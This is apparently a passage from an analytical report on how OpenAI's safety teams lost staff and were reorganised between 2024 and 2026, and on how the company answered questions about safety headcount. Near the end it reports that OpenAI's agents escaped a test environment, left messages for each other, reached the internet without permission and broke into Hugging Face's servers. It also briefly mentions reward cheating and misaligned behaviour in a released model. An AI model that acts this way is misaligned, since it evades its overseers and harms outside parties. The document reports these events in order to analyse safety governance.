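Not everyone on the list left by "individually giving up", as Kokotajlo described it. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, wrote that OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information, and The Information reported the same of Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that the supposed leak was a document about safety he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. If both men are among Kokotajlo's fourteen, at most twelve of the thirty (40%) gave up.

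### The authors of one Superalignment paper

A list of departures leaves out the people who stayed, so it can't show what share of a group remained. A list drawn up beforehand for another purpose is a better starting point. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Superalignment's best-known paper, listed twelve authors when it came out in December 2023, before any of them had left.

The paper studied how people might supervise an AI smarter than they are, with a much less capable model standing in for the people. The researchers trained GPT-4 on the weaker model's answers, many of them wrong, and found that GPT-4 usually ended up more accurate than the weaker model.

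Seven of the twelve authors (58%) had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024: Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Aschenbrenner, Leike, Sutskever and Wu. The other five were Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar. None of them appears among the reported departures of 2024, and Baker and Gao still worked at OpenAI in 2026. Between two and five authors were therefore still at the company at the end of 2024, most likely all five (42%). Kokotajlo's figures imply that 53% of his group remained in August.

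The two results are close, since one person changes the authors' share by eight percentage points. The authors were also unusual in that two ran the team and OpenAI dismissed another two. Three of the remaining eight (38%) resigned.

According to Kahn's article, about 25 people remained on the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it in May. Adding Leike, Sutskever, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov gives about 30 members at the start of the year, if nobody else joined or left in between. This matches the size Leike had forecast, but it is harder to reconcile with Kokotajlo's estimate. Superalignment alone would have been as big as his whole group, which most likely also included people from governance and Preparedness.

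Perhaps he left out some Superalignment members whose work he considered ordinary research, or perhaps 30 was too low. If the group had 40 members, 14 exits would be a serious loss, but 35% rather than "nearly half".

### Quiet exits and changes of job

Public lists also miss people who leave without announcing it publicly. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left in mid-November 2024 but didn't announce it until late January 2025, so a count made at the end of 2024 would have included him as still employed. Adler had a public following and wrote about his exit, but a junior engineer who only updated an online profile might never be counted.

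Internal moves are even harder to track. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had succeeded Madry as head of Preparedness the previous July, had given up the role weeks earlier and become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had announced the change on LinkedIn. A spokesperson said he would probably still be involved in preparedness "in some capacity". Preparedness lost its leader twice in under a year, though neither move counts as a departure from OpenAI.

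The number of departures depends on whether it includes people who changed jobs within OpenAI. The safety committee that OpenAI created in May 2024 included board members and five of the company's technical leaders: Madry, Weng, Schulman, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By April 2025, Weng and Schulman had left the company and Madry had moved to another job there. Three of the five therefore remained at OpenAI, but only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar roles.

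### Leike's resignation and the 20% pledge

Leike gave the fullest explanation of any of those who left. On Tuesday 14 May 2024, soon after Sutskever announced his own departure, Leike posted only "I resigned", and he gave his reasons that Friday. Fortune (2024) quoted him as writing that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking ...". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

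The complaint about computing power is the easiest to check, because OpenAI publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" when it launched Superalignment in July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of that computing power.

According to these sources, Superalignment got its computing power from a company budget that managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could request extra "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, vice-president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

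Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. The pledge could have meant:

- a fifth of the chips in every year, or 2,000 chips throughout;
- 5% a year for four years, or 500 chips throughout;
- 1% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, or 100 chips at first and 1,700 at the end.

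On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power until mid-2026 and still been on schedule. Leike had told Wiblin that the computing power was for the problem and not necessarily for the team, so OpenAI could also have counted alignment work done elsewhere in the company. Kahn's reporting therefore shows that Superalignment did not get a fifth of the computing power, but it does not show that OpenAI broke the pledge on every reading. Still, if OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power later, it had little reason to close the team after ten months. OpenAI could have explained its own reading to Kahn, but it did not respond to his questions.

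The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. They may have been friends of Leike's who shared his grievances. Five said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the board then reinstated him, but one said that the team had faced the same trouble from the start. This disagreement suggests that they weren't simply repeating an agreed story.

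When the shortage of computing power began affects which explanation is more likely. The sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it computing power, and that he played no part in running it after that November. If the shortage mostly began then, Superalignment may have lost out because Sutskever had backed the losing side in a boardroom fight. If it began in July, OpenAI's leaders probably never gave the team the priority they had announced.

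A shortage of chips hurt Superalignment more than it would have hurt most teams of 25 people, because Leike was relying on AI to do nearly all the research. The team still produced its December 2023 paper, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Someone who joined to work on those ideas had a good reason to leave even if the team's headcount was growing.

### What the others said

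Kokotajlo gave reasons similar to Leike's. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders and their ability to handle AGI responsibly. He told Goldman that his worries began before the attempt to fire Altman, and that the removal of three board members focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He wished he had left sooner.

Hetzner reported that Sutskever wrote he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. The project turned out to be his own company, which aims to build safe superintelligence. Schulman said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on research, not because OpenAI failed to support such work.

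Friendly statements from May 2024 are weak evidence of what departing employees thought, because criticism could be very expensive. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made them sign an agreement that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the rule existed. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it and the company was changing its paperwork. Sutskever announced his departure before Altman said this, so his praise reveals little about what he thought. Schulman left nearly three months afterwards, so his statement deserves more weight.

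Brundage gave more mixed reasons for leaving. He said OpenAI had put growing limits on what he could publish. He also thought warnings about AI would be more convincing from an independent researcher, since people often dismiss them as hype when they come from the industry. But he had asked Altman for comments on a draft of his announcement, and he encouraged people to keep working at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because it might compromise his independence.

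An ordinary office grievance may have played a part too. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, pointed out that early employees of fast-growing technology companies often lose parts of their jobs to newly hired senior staff, which people in Silicon Valley call "getting layered". Brundage had once worked on safety testing, current AI policy and AGI. By October 2024 his job covered only AGI, and OpenAI was about to give his economists to Ronnie Chatterji. Meyer suggested that this might have finally prompted him to leave. That is a reasonable guess, but Brundage never said so.

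### Rival employers and ordinary turnover

Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI staff founded, hired at least six of the fourteen: Leike, Schulman, Burns, Kirchner, Markov and Uesato. Researchers with their skills were scarce, and some of the six may have left for a better offer. It is hard to tell whether they did or whether they had lost faith in OpenAI, because a researcher who thought that OpenAI had become careless would also want to work at a company with a stronger reputation for safety.

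Schulman's later career supports the more ordinary explanation, at least in his own case, because OpenAI's treatment of safety can hardly explain why he left Anthropic. According to Obsolete, he left in February 2025, after about six months, for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup which Murati founded. Weng also joined the startup.

People outside the safety teams were also leaving. Murati resigned in the autumn of 2024. Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years, left in August 2024 because he had concluded that the company was breaking copyright law when it trained its models. The safety departures should be compared with OpenAI's normal turnover rate, but the company does not publish one.

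It is still possible to work out how high that rate would have to be to explain Kokotajlo's numbers. If 16 of 30 people remained after eight months, the share who stayed was 0.533. At the same pace, the share staying for a full year would be

**0.533^(12/8) ≈ 0.39**

so about 61% of the staff would leave each year. If the exits began in November 2023 and took ten months, the rate would be about 53%. With a starting group of 40 instead of 30, fourteen exits in eight months would still mean about 48% a year.

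At a turnover of 10% a year, a group of thirty would lose about two people in eight months. It would lose four at 20% and about six at 30%, which is a high rate for an employer. Unless OpenAI's normal turnover was extraordinarily high, it probably accounts for fewer than half of the fourteen departures. The calculation can't show why the others left. When a team's leaders resign and the company closes the team, some members will look for new jobs regardless of their views on safety.

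### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Safety leaders continued to leave after 2024. Gizmodo listed Andrea Vallone among them. She had led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage. Her work dealt with people who were already using ChatGPT, so her exit wouldn't count as a loss of AGI safety staff under Kokotajlo's definition. Joshua Achiam resigned in July 2026, five months after he became chief futurist, and Johannes Heidecke's departure became public four days later.

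David Robinson resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Each report describes how the company tested a new model and what dangers it found. Robinson is harder to classify because his reports covered current models but some of the dangers were catastrophic.

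Robinson explained in an essay for The Atlantic why he left. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but argued that this approach no longer works because failures can do more harm as AI becomes more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where planning is slow and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quoted him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working. He objected to the pace of launches. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken".

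If Robinson was right, hiring more safety staff would not have solved the problem, because they would have had the same short time between launches. He and Leike both thought OpenAI put its products first, but Leike complained that his team lacked resources, while Robinson worried mainly about how the whole company worked.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the same time. It confirmed this on 9 October, after the three had published a letter about it. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said it had parted ways with them "last week", so the dismissals may have happened at the end of September. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

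The researchers gave a different account. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, part of the dispute goes back to July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

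Balesni worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the three had mishandled.

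Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have shared information with METR against company policy because he thought the investigators needed it. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the policy and the messages, and neither is public. The letter also said that the dismissals had discouraged other employees from speaking freely about safety. That could lead to more resignations, or to more departures without a public explanation.

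Korbak and Balesni were not among the staff Kokotajlo described in 2024. In July 2025 Korbak still worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, so OpenAI must have hired them later, for the kind of work that Kokotajlo said it was marginalising. Their hiring attracted far less attention than their dismissal, so a count based on news reports would include the two losses but miss the two hires.

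## Teams dissolved and their staff reassigned

Most of the people on OpenAI's closed safety teams stayed at the company, at least at first. When a company closes a team, only the team's name is certain to disappear, and the name is the part outsiders can see. The company can deal with the manager, staff, budget and tasks separately. The people get new managers and usually keep their pay. The budget goes back to someone more senior, who may or may not spend it on the same work. The tasks might follow the people, go to somebody else or stop.

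OpenAI had already replaced one safety division before the closures of 2024. Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. That December, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), The Information reported that the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Superalignment was only loosely a replacement, because it had existed since July and did quite different work from the trust and safety division.

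### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI confirmed the end of Superalignment in the week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI was already breaking up the team while both leaders still worked there, and their resignations can't be the whole reason for the closure. But the company had a motive to say this, since otherwise it would have had to admit that the team collapsed when its leaders left.

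About 25 people were still on the team. Carrier Management (2024), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had reassigned "some" of them to other groups, so it is unclear what happened to the rest. Schulman took charge of alignment research but left for Anthropic in August, so the reassigned researchers worked under him for less than three months. Burns, Kirchner and Wu, who were probably among the 25, had also left by the end of August, though a count made the week the team closed would have included all three among those who stayed.

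### Preparedness, July 2024

The Preparedness team kept its name that summer, but Altman announced that Quiñonero Candela and Weng would take over from Madry as its leaders. He called the change "part of unifying our safety work", Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters. The Information had reported that researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work. Madry stayed at OpenAI, and a spokesperson said he would have a bigger role in the research organisation.

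Weng already ran Safety Systems, and by December 2025 Preparedness had become part of that unit, though OpenAI never announced a closure.

The team's written rules remained in place as its leaders changed. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted that OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, shortly after the newsletter had asked the company about Quiñonero Candela leaving the role. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness.

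### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Nobody succeeded Brundage as head of AGI Readiness in October 2024. Quartz reported that OpenAI divided the staff between Chatterji and other teams. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness*, the team had developed OpenAI's five stages of AI progress, a scale for describing how close the company is to AGI. It is unclear who took over applying the scale after the team dissolved.

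Campbell recalled that about half of the team left despite the reassignments. She wrote in her farewell post that she had been on the Policy Research team, where she worked closely with Brundage, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. A search for former members of "AGI Readiness" could therefore miss her. Either the two names referred to much the same group or people moved between the two teams.

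OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. Platformer mentioned no resignations in its report on the closure, but at least one team member, Achiam, resigned about five months later.

Some of the work may have moved twice. Brundage had been arranging for Mission Alignment to take on several AGI Readiness projects, and any still running in early 2026 needed their third team in about sixteen months. Each move takes time, because a new manager has to learn what a project is for and decide whether to keep funding it, and projects can end in the process without anyone deciding to cancel them.

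### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI changed who was in charge of its safety teams without closing any of them. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her. Maxwell Zeff, who saw the memo and reported on it for WIRED, wrote that Heidecke told colleagues he was leaving that same week, after the reorganisation.

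Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led Safety Systems for about two years. OpenAI restructured before he left, unlike at AGI Readiness, where it broke up the team after the leader resigned. Heidecke might have left because he had lost his place near the top of the company, or OpenAI might have planned the merger knowing that he wanted to go. He gave no reason in Zeff's report.

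According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. More changes followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July. It cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

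### Does Preparedness still exist?

The Preparedness team kept its leader through the merger. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness at that point.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, divided its work by subject, and given areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity to senior people in existing teams. According to a summary of the report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), Scandinaro would now study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

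Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring. He said the company's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. But one of the Financial Times' sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that staff were not focused enough.

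OpenAI then rejected the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the Financial Times' story. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

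OpenAI and the Financial Times describe nearly the same arrangement, in which specialists in different groups each lead one area of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists are still a team. OpenAI can reasonably call them a team because they share a boss and assess models for the same kinds of danger, though the Financial Times's view that they aren't one is also reasonable if they sit in separate groups and nobody runs Preparedness full-time.

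The easiest way to refute the newspaper's story would have been to name the current head of preparedness. The spokesperson instead named Jain, whom OpenAI called "our head of safety" and who is responsible for much more than catastrophic risks, which is some evidence for the newspaper's account. Scandinaro may be the leader for self-improvement whom the spokesperson mentioned, in which case he went from overseeing every area to overseeing one. A list of the team's members and their manager would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published one.

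The Preparedness Framework is separate from the Preparedness team. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the work it describes has continued. But since the end of July, the team's size has depended on whether one counts the three leaders, everyone who works for them, or nobody.

### The case for integration

Chen's memo contains OpenAI's clearest argument for moving safety staff closer to the people who build its models. He wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence", with much less time between releases, and that as a result "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, he said safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

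Frequent releases put more pressure on a separate safety team. In a hypothetical company where the team needs three weeks to test each finished model, testing takes up 12% of a 26-week release cycle but 38% of an eight-week one, and managers will press the team to hurry. If the team finds a serious problem in the last week, the company must either delay the launch or patch a model it has already trained. A safety researcher who works with the training team might notice in the second week that the model is earning rewards by cheating, when fixing the problem means changing one part of the training.

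Like OpenAI, Google and Meta had spread their safety staff around by May 2024. Axios reported that all three companies argued that safety work should take place throughout the company rather than in an isolated team. OpenAI's history gives this argument some support, since the practical alignment work behind ChatGPT grew into a much larger project after it spread from the alignment team to the rest of the company.

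OpenAI promised deeper integration when it closed Superalignment, but two years later Chen described the worst coordination problems the company had ever had. Faster releases may explain this, as he suggested, but the earlier integration may also not have worked very well.

### What a separate team protects

Critics told Axios in 2024 that a dedicated team is the best way to give safety work the resources it needs and a role in company decisions. The Next Web reported a similar objection to the 2026 merger, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product.

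The simplest effect of reassigning safety researchers is that they can have less time for safety research, even if the company cuts no safety staff. A researcher on a safety team has a manager whose success depends on safety work. If she moves to a group building a model, her new manager has a launch date to meet. He may value her research and still ask her to spend this week fixing a bug, and the next week too.

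Superalignment was a separate team and still did not get the computing power it expected, which weakens the argument about budgets. But having a separate team did make the shortfall visible. OpenAI had publicly pledged computing power when it announced the team, so members could compare the pledge with what they received, and reporters could ask about the difference. That comparison is much harder if alignment research shares a budget with everything else.

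Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so if a safety finding would hold up an important research project, she has to weigh the two. She may be tempted to give the finding less weight than the head of a separate safety team would. But she can order the delay herself, while a separate head might only be able to ask for it. Which arrangement is safer depends on how Glaese uses her authority and on whether a separate head would have the authority to delay research.

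The Next Web worried that, with Preparedness broken up, "no single team now holds the whole picture". For example, one specialist might find that a new model is fairly good at breaking into computers, and another that it is fairly good at working for days without help. Each result might be acceptable by itself, but together they could mean that the model can break into a system and stay there. Someone would have to read both reports to notice this.

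OpenAI could answer that Jain reads both, since the specialists report to her. The board also has a Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says the committee oversees safety practices "across all of OpenAI", and it appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the committee in 2026. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* lists independent governance among the changes the committee recommended after its first 90-day review. The committee therefore restores, at board level, some of the independence that the teams lost. Its members can question a launch, but they can't run the tests themselves and depend on what the company's staff tell them.

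### What evidence would decide it

OpenAI has the records that would show which side is right. Four kinds would be particularly useful, if the company compared them before and after each reorganisation:

- how many weeks before launch safety staff first get to test a model;
- how often their findings delay, change or cancel a launch;
- how much working time and computing power safety research receives;
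- how long a warning takes to reach someone who can stop the work.

Even these would need careful interpretation, because models became more capable and releases more frequent during the same period. A rise in delayed launches could mean that safety staff had gained influence or that the models had become more dangerous. A comparison with a company that kept its safety teams separate would help, but no one seems to have published one.

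The best available evidence comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious this was. Those weeks fell mostly or entirely before the merger. The incident equally supports Chen's complaint about coordination, because one part of the company knew something that another part needed, and the critics, because nobody had the whole picture.

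OpenAI did not say whether the team that noticed the problem was a safety team, so it is unclear from the incident whether closer integration would have helped. The company responded by writing clearer rules about when to pass on a warning, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Those rules would be useful whether or not safety staff had their own team.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also delayed the release of Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The merged organisation can therefore delay an important launch, but this delay followed a public break-in at another company, when almost any structure would have led to one. A better test would be a launch that OpenAI postponed because of a private warning from its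 safety staff, before any harm occurred.

The earlier structure doesn't have a clearly better record. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same week Heidecke told staff he was leaving, and Zeff noted that the company itself had reported concerning forms of misaligned behaviour in the model compared with previous models. The safety teams may have examined this behaviour and judged it acceptable, or they may have lacked the power to object. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the decision for outsiders to tell.

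### A team of 25, counted two ways

In a hypothetical case, a company closes a safety team of 25 people. Ten leave the company and fifteen move to other teams. The team's headcount falls from 25 to zero, but the company retains fifteen of the original staff, or 60%.

Counting by task means asking what each of the fifteen does now. Six continue their safety research full time under new managers. Five spend half their time on it and the other half on product work. The last four work only on products. In full-time equivalents, the safety research still getting done is

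**6 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0 = 8.5**

which is 34% of the original 25. If four people who were never on the team now do the same research full time, the total rises to 12.5, or half.

| What is counted | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the team | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Original staff still at the company | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Original staff's time on the old tasks, in FTE | 25 | 8.5 | 34% |
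| Everyone's time on the old tasks, in FTE | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |

Without the four newcomers, safety research could range from zero FTE, if all fifteen had moved to product work, to 15 FTE, if all had kept their old tasks. The team's headcount and the number of staff retained would be the same in both cases.

A count by team can also miss an increase. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many. Moving 40 engineers for three months, for example, would add 10 FTE of work over a year (40 × 3/12), but no safety team's headcount would change if the engineers stayed on their old teams' lists.

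## How OpenAI answered questions about safety staffing

OpenAI has flatly denied some reports about its safety teams, but it did not dispute Kokotajlo's figures when Fortune published them. It has mostly answered questions about safety staff by talking about its values, methods or computing power.

### Replies to resignations and reporters

Leike's complaints in May 2024 were about priorities and computing power, so OpenAI had no headcount claim to dispute. Altman wrote on X that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. A day later Brockman posted a longer statement for himself and Altman. They listed what OpenAI had done to prepare for AGI, such as raising awareness of its risks, and said nobody had a proven method for reaching it safely. They gave no figures for staff or computing power.

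That July, five US senators wrote to Altman and asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour its 20% pledge. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was still committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years. He added that the company had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company rather than for one team.

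Leike had also said that the computing power was not only for his team, but he meant work on aligning superintelligence, while Kwon's answer covered safety in general. By Kwon's definition, the chips used to train ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with crimes could count towards the 20%. Kwon gave the senators a figure for computing power, but it was a looser commitment than the original pledge.

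OpenAI had its clearest opportunity to correct a headcount in August 2024, when Kokotajlo made his claim. Goldman's article first appeared with his figures of 30 and 16 but without a comment from OpenAI, and she added a spokesperson's statement the next day. The spokesperson said the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial.

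OpenAI did not deny the figures, which is weak evidence that they were roughly right. If only three people had left, the spokesperson could have ended the story by saying so. But correcting the figure to ten would have confirmed that OpenAI had lost a third of the group and given reporters another headline, so OpenAI had reason to avoid the subject unless Kokotajlo was badly wrong.

When Brundage resigned that October, OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. When Weng left in November, the company thanked her and said it was confident that Safety Systems would continue to play a key role. Neither statement included a team size, though Weng gave one in her farewell message.

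OpenAI was more direct in August 2026, when it denied having disbanded Preparedness, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). It was equally direct that October about dismissing three safety researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had not abandoned a recent safety commitment, which the three feared it might go back on.

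| Date | What prompted the reply | OpenAI's answer | Staff numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Leike's criticism | The company has more to do | No number to dispute, none given |
| Summer 2024 | Senators' letter | 20% of computing resources for safety | Gave a number for computing power only |
| August 2024 | Kokotajlo's figures | Pride in its record | Changed the subject |
| October 2024 | Brundage's resignation | Support for his decision | No number to dispute, none given |
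| November 2024 | Weng's resignation | Confidence in her team | None given |
| August 2026 | Report that Preparedness had closed | Denied it | Disputed the closure, gave no number |
| October 2026 | Three dismissals | Denied the alleged motive | Disputed the reason, gave no number |

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Reporters usually want a reply within hours, which may be too little time for a company to agree on a careful count of its safety staff. A written survey gives companies more time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sends AI companies a questionnaire about twice a year before grading them on safety.

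One survey question covers each company's teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". For each team, the company should give the name and mission, say whether the team works on immediate product safety or on "forward-looking/fundamental research", and give the approximate number of technical staff (researchers and research engineers) in full-time equivalents. The company should count each person only once, under their main team.

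In its question, the institute addresses most of the difficulties in counting OpenAI's staff by supplying a definition, accepting an approximate answer and ruling out double counting. Dana, the hypothetical engineer, would be counted under product safety, and a researcher studying how to supervise AI smarter than people would be counted under forward-looking research. That second category is close to what Kokotajlo meant by AGI safety, though a technical count leaves out governance staff.

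OpenAI answered this question in one sentence for the July 2025 edition, in a response that the Future of Life Institute published in full. OpenAI said it had "multiple teams across safety research" covering safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance. It did not name any of the teams or give any numbers.

By December OpenAI had given a little more detail in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It named two leaders, Heidecke for Safety Systems and Glaese for Alignment, and listed seven "subteams and projects". These included mechanistic interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and work on preventing "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI again did not give the number of staff.

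The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the same two leaders and the same seven entries, plus Preparedness, but still gives no headcount. The list was soon out of date because Heidecke's departure became public that month, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

OpenAI's list mixes teams with projects, and one person could work on several projects, so its eight entries do not represent eight teams. For example, it lists "Preparedness" and "dangerous capability evaluations" separately, although Preparedness was set up mainly to do such evaluations. The extra entry also does not show that OpenAI added a team, because Preparedness already existed when the company left it off the December list.

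Other companies' answers give some idea of what OpenAI could have written:

| Edition | OpenAI | xAI | Z.ai | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | "Multiple teams", no number | 4 | Refused | Did not take part | Did not take part |
| December 2025 | Seven subteams and projects, no number | No answer | 20 to 30 | Teams named, no number | No answer |
| July 2026 | Eight subteams and projects, no number | Did not take part | "10+" | Teams named, no number | No answer |

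Meta, which first took part in the survey in July 2026, named its teams but didn't give their sizes. None of the three companies with the highest grades (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) has given the institute a headcount. OpenAI also took part in July 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and the institute praised it for having "engaged comprehensively" with the survey.

The answers from Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, show that a headcount can also be misleading. In July 2025 the company refused to answer because the matter was confidential. In December it reported 20 to 30 people, and in July 2026 "10+". The December figure covered three teams, including one for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, while the July 2026 figure covered only a "Safety Center". The apparent halving of Z.ai's safety staff may therefore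 reflect only a change in which teams it counted.

OpenAI did answer other parts of the survey at length, including several paragraphs on how it responds to emergencies. It said that it had no written policy requiring it to tell outside authorities when a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk, and that outside safety tests took place after the model was already in broad use within the company. A lack of time therefore doesn't explain the missing staff number, and OpenAI was evidently willing to make some admissions that could lower its grade.

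The institute's reviewers had raised staffing themselves. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), their advice to OpenAI began with "Rebuild lost safety team capacity". The summaries of recommendations in the next two editions don't repeat this, but OpenAI had given the institute no numbers showing that it had rebuilt its teams. The reviewers may have thought other problems were more urgent, such as the lack of measurable limits in OpenAI's safety framework.

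OpenAI's public response to the December index was also general. According to The American Bazaar, a spokesperson said that the company shares its "safety frameworks, evaluations, and research" to improve industry standards, and that it invests heavily in this area.

### The figure given in court

The closest thing to an official total is the figure of about 200 people that Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, gave under oath in court in May 2026. OpenAI left the number out of its answers to the institute's survey, which it completed within a few weeks of his testimony. In one answer, OpenAI mentions something it published "in early May", and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

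Kolter's figure and the blank survey answer may not conflict. His figure included people who investigate misuse and write rules for the models, while the survey asked only for researchers and engineers. An answer of 200 would probably have overstated OpenAI's technical safety research staff. A correct answer would have been lower, perhaps much lower, and journalists would have compared it with the figure from the trial. OpenAI therefore had a reason to leave the answer blank even if both numbers were respectable.

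### What the law requires

In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how it follows new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither requires OpenAI to publish the size of its safety teams.

The California act, as passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, respond to serious incidents and govern this work internally. A company can meet these requirements by describing its procedures and committees, without stating how many people do the work.

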